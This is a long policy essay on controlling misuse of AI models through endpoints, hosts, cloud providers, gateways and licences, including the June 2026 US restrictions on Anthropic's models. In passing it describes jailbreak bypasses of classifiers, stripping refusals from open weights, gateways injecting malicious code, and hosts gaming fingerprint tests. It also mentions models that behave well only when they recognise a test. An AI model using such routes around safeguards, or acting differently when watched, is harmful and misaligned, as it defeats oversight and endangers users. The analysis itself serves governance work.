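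The gap also depends partly on the provider's controls. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve Kimi K3. If he is right, a provider that made distillation harder would also delay the arrival of an open-weight model that matches its own.

### What a few months are worth

Controls can be valuable even if, as supporters of the substitution argument tend to say, they only buy time. The tally of flaws that Project Glasswing's partners found, for example, covers only April to July 2026, a period not much longer than the gap in most of these estimates. If defenders can repair flaws faster than open-weight models catch up, a four-month delay permanently prevents some attacks. The Firefox result weakens this argument, because it means that publishing a repair now gives attackers a head start over everyone who has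 not yet installed it.

Governments can do less with that time to prepare for biological weapons. They can stockpile vaccines and ask DNA manufacturers to screen orders, but these measures take years, and four months of work cannot make people immune to an unknown pathogen. The length of the gap therefore matters less than whether anyone ever publishes a model above the dangerous level.

Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Endpoint controls therefore protect the abilities that closed models have gained in the last few months. This is useful if each new generation brings new dangers, but it does nothing about a dangerous ability that appeared two generations ago and that anyone with the hardware can now use.

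### Hardware, skill and convenience

Suppose the gap for some ability has closed. A refused user still has to get the other model running.

The largest models don't fit on a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, so running the model takes at least eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. If each chip costs $5 an hour to rent, a 40-hour week comes to $1,600. That would deter a teenager with a grudge but not a criminal gang, and smaller models that are good enough for many crimes cost far less. A user can also avoid the expense by using a host that runs the model, but the host then becomes a mediator.

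One skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result, and after that everyone else needs only to find the file. The need for skill is therefore a weaker barrier than it looks, even though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects many users to lack the ability or the motive to remove safeguards themselves.

The convenience of hosted models may give more protection than either safeguard, because even serious offenders seem to vary in how much trouble they will take to run a model themselves. The South Korean bank attacker probably used a reseller's endpoint for an open-weight model, while the propaganda network CopyCop ran its own copies.

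Suppose 1,000 people ask a model behind an endpoint for something harmful and get a refusal. Perhaps 900 give up, 80 try another company's service, and 20 install their own model. The refusal has stopped most of the misusers even though a perfect substitute exists. That prevents most of the harm if they wanted to make sexual images of a classmate, but if they wanted to build a weapon, nearly all the danger probably came from the 20. These proportions are invented, and I know of no study that measures them, but with any realistic proportions the endpoint's controls would have some effect on impulsive misuse and very little on determined misuse.

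### Whether to publish the most capable weights

Since a release is permanent, the developer has to decide whether to release the weights before knowing how people will use the model. Toh and Jain argue that access should narrow as capability rises, and propose three tiers. Anyone could anonymously download models meant for learning. Models for research and development would require registration and identity checks, which would become stricter as the models improve. Nobody could download the most capable models, and only vetted organisations could use them, through an endpoint that logs their requests.

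A regulator or standards body would rate each model on its capability, its autonomy, the seriousness of the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, then apply the strictest tier that any of these ratings indicates. A moderately capable model that can acquire its own servers would therefore be in the top tier.

Toh and Jain concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless of the rules, so their scheme would make such releases rarer and more expensive without ending them. This is a large concession, because a single release anywhere gives everyone the substitute. Rarer releases would still lengthen the gap, and the scheme's value depends on how much they lengthen it.

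Barnett makes a different argument, that releasing weights could limit governments' options if they later decide AI development has become too dangerous and want to halt or slow it. Training a leading model can take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, so inspectors could enforce a limit by watching a fairly small number of data centres. Running the finished model takes only a few chips. If the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model were public, governments would have to watch every small cluster that could run it, which Barnett thinks could be effectively impossible. Governments that keep weights private can still allow their release later, but they can't undo a release.

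The argument doesn't apply to every release. Barnett's plan would let people keep running existing models, on the assumption that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. But that category includes models that could greatly speed up the development of dangerous successors, or be modified to do so, and Barnett doubts that anyone can recognise the point of no return in advance. A cautious government that accepted this would stop releases well before the danger was certain, and would give up the benefits of openness while it waited.

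A hospital that runs its own model doesn't have to send patients' records to a provider or negotiate over who may read the logs. Researchers who have the weights can examine the model's internal calculations and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. The same access helps attackers, who can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Openness also lets people adapt a model to needs that no large company serves. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run offline on a phone. Open-weight models also compete with closed ones, so a customer who dislikes a provider's prices, refusals or record-keeping can switch to one. In September 2026 Mozilla found that the best open-weight models scored three points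 below the leading closed model on one index, at 60 percent of the price.

The two sides disagree less about the cassava model than their slogans suggest, since Toh and Jain would keep its weights open. People who want to adapt a model or keep their data private often need only a decent one. But a model that is years behind puts little competitive pressure on the leaders, and some safety research has to study the newest abilities to be useful. Withholding the most capable weights would therefore do the most harm to competition and this kind of research, and would give the companies that hold those weights more power over everyone else.

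One way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already get. Moonshot's cuts follow this logic, since they kept K3.1 Pro below a rival that was already public. The method's weakness is that small increases compound. If ten releases in a row each make attackers 5 percent more effective, the total increase is 63 percent, although each developer could truthfully call its own contribution minor.

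A developer can also delay releasing the weights until it has seen how people misuse the model through its endpoint. Moonshot left 12 days for this. Struppek and colleagues published their bypass on 9 November, five days after the weights came out. By then, Moonshot could add a check to its own endpoint but not to other people's copies.

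## Hosts, cloud companies and licences as substitutes

After a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies may still have some control over how people use the model. Running a large model is expensive, so many people buy inference from a host, which can refuse requests and keep logs. If every host refuses, a user can rent machines from a cloud company, which has weaker control. The developer also keeps whatever rights its licence gives it.

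The protection that hosts offer depends on how many people use them. It is unclear how much users prefer hosted models to running their own copies, according to Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub.

### Who serves the models

In May 2026, *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) listed 78 endpoints run by 33 providers. It included only endpoints that anyone could sign up for.

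| Kind of provider | Endpoints | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers, mostly serving their own models | 13 | Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek |
| Large cloud companies | 11 | Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI |
| Companies that run models on chips of their own design | 6 | Cerebras, Groq |
| Specialists that run models on pooled chips and charge by use | 32 | Together, Fireworks, DeepInfra |
| Aggregators, which pass requests to other providers | 4 | OpenRouter, Vercel AI Gateway |
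| Clouds that mainly rent out chips | 4 | Services running on CoreWeave |
| Decentralised networks of machines with many owners | 3 | io.net, Akash |
| Specialists in images, video or voice | 5 | ElevenLabs, fal.ai |

Gao and colleagues collected 19 endpoints for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and 16 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. If one host bans someone from gpt-oss-120B, that person has more than a dozen others to try. These counts are not market shares, because the researchers deliberately collected many endpoints for these two open-weight models so that they could compare the endpoints.

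### What two large hosts check, block and keep

Ansari compared providers' documentation from May 2026, including that of Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, which both serve models from many developers.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An AWS account, with permissions for each user or program | A Google Cloud account, with similar permissions and extra consent steps for some advanced models |
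| Blocking | A filter that the customer pays for and configures | Four categories of harm with adjustable thresholds, plus fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data |
| Records | Audit logs of account activity | Audit logs, plus abuse monitoring with a 90-day standard tier and a 60-day tier for models such as Claude Fable and Mythos |

The account systems show which account sent a request, but Ansari does not count this as a full identity check like those banks do. A criminal with a false name and a working payment card may still get an account.

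The adjustable filters mainly protect customers from their own users. A bank with a public chatbot has good reason to buy Amazon's filter, but someone who wants help with a crime does not, and would set Google's thresholds as loosely as possible. The useful controls against that person are the ones customers cannot switch off, such as Google's fixed filters and the host's own search for abuse.

Hosts can also be stricter than the developer. Google runs its own detector for suspected child abuse material on images that customers send to Claude, in addition to Anthropic's filters.

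For an open-weight model, the host may be the only party that can check how the model is used. Partnership on AI therefore recommends that hosts monitor the inference they sell and enforce their terms directly. Because a host runs the model, it could also use a probe like Anthropic's.

Such a check doesn't have to cost much. The cheapest endpoint for gpt-oss-120B charged 20 cents per million tokens. If that whole price went to computing, the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2025 would add nearly 5 cents, which is a lot in a business that competes on price. A probe that increased computing by 1 percent would add a fifth of a cent.

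### The least strict host

Suppose 19 hosts serve the same model, and each has a 90 percent chance of refusing a particular harmful request. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.9^19, or about 14 percent, so a user who tries them all will probably get an answer. Using the same filter would make the hosts' decisions much more alike, but a single host without it would be enough for a user to get an answer, and whoever finds that host can tell others.

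Competition can also make hosts more lenient. A strict filter costs a host money and drives away some honest customers through false alarms. But hosts also have reasons to be strict, since criminals often pay with stolen cards and large businesses may avoid a host with a bad reputation. These pressures probably keep most big hosts reasonably careful, but a refused user needs to find only one small host that is lenient.

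### Renting the machine

A user who can't find a willing host can rent chips by the hour and run the model on them. The cloud company can still shut the machines down, but it normally doesn't see the requests sent to the model.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should give cloud companies four roles in overseeing advanced AI. As securers, they would protect weights and data from theft. As record-keepers, they would record how much computing power each customer used. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether they are running the work they declared. As enforcers, they would cut off customers who break the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they keep passenger records, check passports and refuse boarding.

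Much of this was feasible in 2024. Cloud companies already keep billing records and can close accounts at any time. They can probably use data on hardware activity to tell large-scale training from large-scale inference and estimate how much computing each uses. Their security is adequate against opportunists but not against skilled, patient and well-funded attackers.

Cloud companies can't tell which model a customer is running, or for what purpose, without looking at the customer's code or data. If someone rents eight chips to run a copy of Kimi K3 with its refusals removed, the cloud company sees only that eight chips are busy. A hospital analysing its own records would look much the same. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing might one day let customers prove such details without revealing their data, but an offender would have no reason to do so unless the cloud company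 required it.

### Why small requests are harder to check

The four roles grew out of a narrower idea. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud companies identify the customers behind advanced AI development, as banks identify their clients.

Large training runs suit this approach because a few identifiable customers each commit to weeks of work. Inference customers, as Ansari points out, send huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. If a careful check costs $500, it adds 0.001 percent to the cost of a $50 million training run, but it equals more than two years of revenue from a customer who spends $20 a month on inference, so the host would lose money by accepting that customer. The host also may not know who is making a request, since the account often belongs to a firm that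 passes on its own users' requests.

The usual way to limit the burden is to exempt small customers, which Heim and colleagues consider an option. This exemption makes sense for training, where more computing tends to produce a more dangerous model, but it works badly for inference, because a hundred answers that help build a weapon might cost $5. Their proposal doesn't cover services that offer ready-made models, though they note that the same tools could help governments regulate those too.

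American proposals have also concentrated on training. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report transactions that could result in the training of certain AI models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). The proposal covers services where the customer can run software "that is not predefined", according to the definition quoted in Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. A rented machine fits that definition, but an endpoint for one fixed model probably does not, because the host has already chosen the software.

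The proposal also raised concerns about privacy, other countries' dependence on American technology companies and the reach of American law abroad, according to Lawfare. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, listed the proposal as not yet enacted, based on a text from March 2025. A bill by Representative Gottheimer would also require customer checks to find foreign entities that use American data centres for training (U.S. House of Representatives, January 2026 text).

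### A rule for every host in one country

The United States could go further and require every company that sells inference from within the country to verify its customers, screen their requests and keep records for 30 days.

| Route to an open-weight model | Would the rule reach it? |
|---|---|
| An American host | Yes, including its customers abroad |
| A gateway that forwards requests to American hosts | Yes at the host, but the host may know only the gateway's name |
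| A foreign host, or a foreign developer's own endpoint | No |
| A machine rented from an American cloud company | Only if the rule covers rented machines, and then without sight of the requests |
| A decentralised network | Only the machines in the United States |
| The user's own machine | No |

The rule would remove the least strict American hosts, so careful ones would no longer lose business to them. It would also stop people who won't bother to look abroad. A determined user would only need a foreign host that accepts their payment. Decentralised networks could be awkward to regulate even within the United States. Ansari notes that they can split one request across machines in several countries, so no single machine's owner has the whole request.

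Honest customers could also move abroad to avoid the identity check or the filter's mistakes. Their data would then go to companies outside American law, which would make it harder for American investigators to get records of any crime. Heim and colleagues therefore consider adoption by many countries essential.

The United States can, however, influence foreign data centres through the American chips inside them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers later transfers of the chips, wherever they are. It is meant to stop companies from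 getting around existing chip restrictions by using computers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

This rule applies only above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed on which an Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800. That is roughly 760 H100s, in one data centre or across several linked ones. Someone who wants eight chips for a stripped copy of Kimi K3 falls far below the threshold. The rule also abolished an export category for model weights that the government had created in January 2025.

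### Twenty mechanisms and a hostile state

A host or cloud company has many possible controls besides identity checks. Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy covers twenty. Six are for monitoring, such as counting the tokens in each request. Seven are for verification, such as cryptographic signatures on an agent's calls to other software. The other seven are for enforcement and include output filters, rate limits and account suspension.

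Ansari chose these from 27 candidates, requiring some academic support and some evidence from vendors for each, and rated them on a four-point scale of readiness. The technology behind fifteen of them is already in commercial use. Two need perhaps two or three more years of work, two need five to ten years of research, and the last, the use of energy or cost as a warning signal, is speculative. The rating is generous in one respect, because it depends only on whether the underlying technology is on sale. Amazon's and Google's account systems count as ready, for example, although neither amounts to a full identity check.

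Ansari then asked how well each mechanism would work against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles: the model's developer, the organisation running it, the user, and someone who fine-tunes it. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, six against a better-equipped user, and three against a user with a state's resources. If the state runs the model itself, Ansari rates none adequate and 17 inadequate.

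The last result is close to true by definition, because nearly all the mechanisms belong to a commercial platform and a state with its own data centre doesn't need one. Ansari gives partial credit to three mechanisms: hardware that can prove what software it is running, signed tool calls, and rate limits. The credit for rate limits is hard to follow. Ansari reasons that the state must still use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a state with enough chips can reach that scale without one.

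The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater, an engineer from outside the field, independently checked the readiness of seven of the twenty mechanisms. The two agreed on five, and the second rater was one step more cautious about the other two, signed tool calls and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Adopting those ratings would have lowered Ansari's headline figure from fifteen to thirteen. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between raters, was 0.74 with near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 without. With only seven items, one changed rating moves the higher figure by about 0.13. Nobody rechecked the ratings against adversaries.

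The evidence is also weakest for the hosts that matter most to a user whom a provider has refused. It comes from documents by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, which Ansari searched for keywords instead of reading in full. A small host with low prices and no compliance staff may have few of the fifteen mechanisms.

Ansari nevertheless found that ten of the mechanisms would be central tools for a cloud platform, more than for a national regulator, a group of countries or an industry body. A platform can impose a filter or a quota on every model it serves, including models whose developers have no such rules.

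### Gateways and the question of which model answered

Some firms reach several providers through a gateway run by an outside company such as OpenRouter. The gateway picks a provider for each request and can try another if the first one fails. A gateway that counted a refusal as a failure could automatically send the request to a less strict host.

The gateway also writes the records that explain its choices and the bill. Wang and Tian (2026) write in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* that a dishonest gateway could substitute a cheaper model, conceal that it switched providers, alter the answer or invent token counts. They cite a study of 428 gateways, which found that some inserted malicious code into the instructions that models send to other software. In one case, money disappeared from a wallet the researchers had set up as a test.

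Their design, from June 2026, lets a customer check the gateway's conduct:

1. The customer specifies which providers and models the gateway may use, in what order, after which kinds of failure, and at what prices.
2. The gateway runs its routing program inside protected hardware, which proves to the customer that it is running the approved program.
3. That program decrypts the request, contacts a permitted provider and returns the answer.
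4. It then signs a record of every attempt, the tokens that the provider reported, the price, and a mathematical fingerprint of the complete answer.
5. The customer's software compares the record with the instructions and the answer it received.

If the customer had allowed provider B only after provider A timed out, the check would reject an answer that came from B before A had timed out, even though B was on the list.

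A prototype completed 30 live requests on AWS. Each request had only one possible route, so this didn't test the switching rules with real providers. In separate measurements, the system added less than half a millisecond to nearly all requests. The design also keeps the text from the rest of the gateway company, which protects customers' secrets but prevents the company's staff from checking it for misuse.

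The signed record proves which provider the gateway contacted, but not which weights the provider ran. Wang and Tian have to trust the provider about that. A provider might store the weights at lower precision to save money, or serve a version altered to remove the model's refusals.

Gao and colleagues look for such differences from outside by sending an endpoint 1,024 fixed prompts and comparing its next-token probabilities with those from a trusted endpoint. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, 13 full-precision endpoints for gpt-oss-120B averaged 99.7, and six that used compressed weights averaged 92.1. The compressed versions also scored 9 points lower on a hard mathematics test.

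All six had product names, such as "Turbo" or "FP8", that indicate compression. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect compression from outside, but not that it can catch a host trying to hide it. Gao and colleagues published their test prompts, so a dishonest host could recognise them and use the proper model only for those prompts. The method also needs token probabilities, which some providers withhold.

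The machine that runs the model would provide stronger proof. Ansari reports that suitable protected hardware is on the market, but none of the four companies offered it through its ordinary inference service in May 2026. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer work for small models but are still far too slow for the largest ones.

### What a licence can do

A licence sets conditions on weights that the developer can no longer control technically. Özcan and colleagues explain that common open-source licences such as MIT and Apache deal mainly with copyright and redistribution, and do little to restrict what people use the software for. Many developers of leading open-weight models write stricter terms. Some limit use by age, location or the size of the user's business, and "responsible AI" licences forbid harmful applications.

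Usually only the rights holder, or someone acting for it, can enforce these terms, according to Partnership on AI. A woman whose classmate made sexual images of her with a downloaded model would therefore normally have to rely on other laws. The developer has no logs from which to detect a breach. If it learns of one, it must identify the user, find a court with jurisdiction over them and pay for a case that is unlikely to earn it anything. Partnership on AI suggests that enforcement may need dedicated funding, and gives no example of a developer that has successfully enforced its terms.

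Özcan and colleagues give an example of a licence that apparently failed. Meta's terms explicitly prohibited military use, yet the Chinese military allegedly used its models. Even if Meta could prove this, an American court could do very little to a foreign army, or to CopyCop, the Russian propaganda network that ran altered copies of Llama. A lawsuit would be a greater threat to an ordinary company with offices and a bank account.

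Hosts advertise which models they serve, so a developer could make customer checks or a filter a condition of hosting its model commercially, and it would know whom to sue if a host ignored the condition. This could be the most practical use of a licence against misuse, though it wouldn't prevent misuse of private copies. A host that doesn't want to check its customers could also serve a model with looser terms instead. Partnership on AI warns that restrictive licences may push users towards more open alternatives and away from the safest models.

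## Who should hold these controls

A provider that can refuse service to people who misuse its model can also refuse anyone else. Some critics object to providers having that power, whether or not they have abused it. Governments can also take over part of that power, as the US government did in June 2026.

### The objection from concentrated power

The objection has three premises:

1. Under mediated access, one company decides who may use a capability that is useful for almost any kind of work.
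2. The company has commercial and political interests that may influence its decisions.
3. People whom it refuses have nobody independent to appeal to.

If all three are true, a handful of companies can favour some people and hold others back without having to justify it.

The first premise is strongest for the newest abilities, because few companies have the strongest models. A refused customer can try another provider or wait some months for an open-weight model that is as good, but a few months can matter a great deal to a security team racing attackers, or to a firm whose competitor was given access.

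There is good evidence that commercial interests affect how providers use these controls. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude that it had given Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, amid press reports that OpenAI would buy the firm. Windsurf's chief executive complained of less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and added that computing power was short. Critics argue that a general-purpose AI model is closer to electricity than to an ordinary product, whose seller can choose its customers without much objection.

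Political interests are harder to judge. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A private firm used its own values to limit what a ministry could do with the models. Some people will see this as restraining an army, and others as overruling an elected government.

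The third premise is mostly true. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification for its cybersecurity programme. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again, but it also decides the repeat applications.

### Shevlane's reply

Shevlane anticipated this objection and replied that the developer does not have to make the decisions. Governments could set the rules, as they do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. Independent civil society bodies could set standards instead, or a central organisation could host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who gets which capabilities.

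He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power. He uses legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom to act as one likes and a power over how others act. People who download a model gain the freedom to use it but no say in how anyone else does. If a town is worried about facial recognition, giving every resident the software doesn't give the town a vote on its use. Shevlane adds that many tools mainly help those who already have authority. Handcuffs are easy to buy, but this hasn't given everyone the power to make arrests, and an employee cannot ask for the company's surveillance system to be used on the boss. A provider could limit abuses of power by denying access to governments that want AI for political repression.

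The distinction is sound but answers only part of the objection. Running their own copy gives people no power over others, but it does free them from the provider's power, which may be all they wanted. The handcuffs comparison also fits surveillance software better than it fits a model that helps a two-person firm write programs.

Whether somebody else should decide depends on who that is. A regulator that published its criteria, gave reasons and answered to a court would largely remove the third premise. The American experience in 2026 shows what can happen when a government steps in before building such a process.

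### The restrictions of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directing officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would work with the government to choose those partners. The order also stated that nothing in this part authorised a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

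Ten days later the government used a different power, export control. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and including its own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

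The administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of this concern. Anthropic understood that the concern came from the bypass found by Amazon's researchers, who had essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The company argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness this narrow, new releases would stop across the industry.

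Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but many outsiders agreed with it. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 54 security professionals and vendors wrote to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director two days after the directive. They argued that spotting insecure code is a basic function of any programming assistant, that other models, including Chinese ones, could do the same, and that the ban took the best tools away from defenders. They asked the government to lift the ban and to assess such risks openly and scientifically in future.

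Alex Stamos, one of the signatories and a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't share. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the ban (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The 54 signatories are only part of the industry, and some of them run companies that might want the models. But Anthropic's later tests support their view, since every model it tried wrote the same demonstration attack. The government may have known more, but it published no evidence that anyone could check.

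On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers. O'Brien describes them as approved by the administration, while OpenAI wrote that their participation "has been shared with the government". OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default. The same day, the government eased a restriction on Anthropic, allowing it to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, though Fable 5 stayed offline.

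Although Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable, it could be released first because the government knew who would receive it and could rely on restricting access. Anyone could sign up for Fable, so its safety depended on the classifiers that Amazon's researchers had bypassed.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* attributes this to a new system for checking nationality, but Anthropic's account mentions only the improved classifier. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for the tests. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing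 tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's bypass would have scored low on added ability.

GPT-5.6 reached the general public on 9 July, after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The day before, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the government had given OpenAI permission to release the model. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

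The official was right about the text of the order, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products overnight, which gave it a strong reason to agree to a request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of export controls made the framework voluntary in name only.

The administration finished the framework in early August but did not plan to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners were unknown to the public and much of the industry. Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A company left off the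 list therefore has no published criteria it can use to challenge its exclusion.

Shevlane was right that a government can take part in decisions about access. But in this case the government became a second decision-maker, and its reasons were even harder to see than the company's.

### A lever for governments

The June directive worked because people used Fable 5 through an endpoint that Anthropic controlled. Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a single letter to the company cut them all off. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, every copy made in the three days before the directive would have kept working. The framework finished in August excludes open models.

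If testers discover a week after a model's release that it reliably helps people make a virus more contagious, a government that can halt the model within hours can prevent nearly all the harm that would otherwise follow. Anyone who thinks such a discovery is likely will be glad that a government has this power.

The same control works just as fast when the evidence is poor or the motive is political. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that opposes the administration, imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. It also imagines them holding back one company's model while releasing one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. These abuses are hypothetical, but unpublished rules would make them hard to detect. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member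 of Congress, made the same complaint, telling reporters that there was "no law", "no process" and "no oversight".

People who start from opposite fears recommend similar rules. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the president. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

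A time limit could address much of both concerns. If an emergency order lapsed after 14 days unless a judge extended it, the government could still stop the virus-making model at once, but it would have had to defend the ban on Fable in court by 26 June. Judges could examine classified evidence in private. They might still defer to officials on national security, as they often do. A company can also lose many customers during two weeks offline.

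### When a country loses access

The customers had no warning and no date for the models' return. Legion, a legal AI start-up, sued on 23 June because members of its development team in Canada had lost access. Even a ban limited to foreigners would have been hard to obey. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a company may break export rules if a foreign employee can use a controlled model indirectly, such as through an internal tool that passes requests to it. The company would need to know which models each of its programs calls and the nationality of everyone who uses those programs.

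Most customers probably suffered less than the headlines suggested, because they could use Anthropic's older models for 19 days. A firm that used Fable to draft emails might hardly have noticed. Security teams lost more because attackers, though they gained nothing from the ban, didn't have to wait for it to end.

The British government sought an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The law firm CMS cites a Reuters report that many large British banks still couldn't use Mythos even though some American institutions could. In July a House of Commons committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for technology, as quoted in the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*. On 18 August the government commissioned an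 urgent review of how losing American models would affect the economy and national security, according to Newton-Smith's *What the Recent Restrictions on Anthropic Mean for Organizations* (2026).

Buying from a second provider doesn't help much if both answer to the same government. In late June, the US government was restricting the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Hosting the equipment locally doesn't help either if somebody else controls it. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* estimates that Britain hosts about 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 percent. Customers likewise lack control over the sealed copies of Claude that Amazon now installs in their data centres.

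A downloaded open-weight model is much harder to withdraw than a hosted one, which is why some organisations prefer to run their own. A ministry could keep Kimi K3 on eight chips as a reserve and use a better hosted model day to day. Even a country with little computing power of its own could afford this, though it could not afford to serve its whole population. The ministry would have to accept a weaker model, do its own monitoring, and decide whether it trusts a Chinese developer.

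Each time a government that uses the endpoint as a safeguard withdraws a model on weak grounds, it gives foreign customers another reason to move to models that no provider can monitor or switch off. The British warnings are about the risk of losing access, so they don't show how many organisations have moved.

### What outside researchers cannot see

Independent researchers could check providers' claims about their models, but they depend on the providers for access. Through an ordinary API, a researcher can send questions and study the answers. Those answers may not show whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, since it could recognise the test without mentioning it. The researcher might find a trace of that recognition in the model's internal calculations, but the API hides these, along with the training data, most of the written reasoning and often the token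 probabilities.

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), a study from the Oxford Martin School, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager reviewed published research and interviewed researchers to find out what access different kinds of work need. Some work needs only a model's answers, but other work requires token probabilities, fine-tuning or access to the model's internals. Researchers also need to know exactly which model they are testing. Bucknall and Trager suggested that developers provide this through special research APIs, with technical and legal protections against leaks.

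The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University, shows that such a service can work. It runs large open-weight models on shared machines for researchers who couldn't afford to run them. A researcher writes a short program that names the internal values to read or change, such as the output of one layer while the model processes a particular word. The project's servers carry out those instructions as they run the model and send back only the values the researcher asked for. A student with a laptop can therefore study a model with hundreds of billions of parameters without downloading it.

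Because those weights are already public, the project has no secrets to protect. A developer of a closed model would have to decide how much detail to reveal. Shevlane asks whether researchers could safely study single neurons or only the activity of whole layers, and suggests that they could send the developer an analysis program to run and receive the results. An API can already leak part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using only what the API returned. One layer is a small part of a model, but the experiment shows why providers are reluctant to return more.

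If the provider chooses which researchers get access, it may favour people who are unlikely to embarrass it. It can also mistake a researcher who tests safeguards for an attacker and close their account. Shevlane suggests that governments could require developers to give outsiders a minimum level of access for studying a model's internals. An independent body could then choose the researchers, while the developer kept the weights.

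### What the law requires of providers

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed binding rules. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. It lists vetting API users and expanding access gradually as possible safeguards, but doesn't require either for every model. Signatories also agree to give suitable independent evaluators free access to their models and not to retaliate over the findings. The Act's separate transparency duties, which TLT (2026) reports came into force on 2 August 2026, cover what people must be told about AI, not who may use it.

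Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

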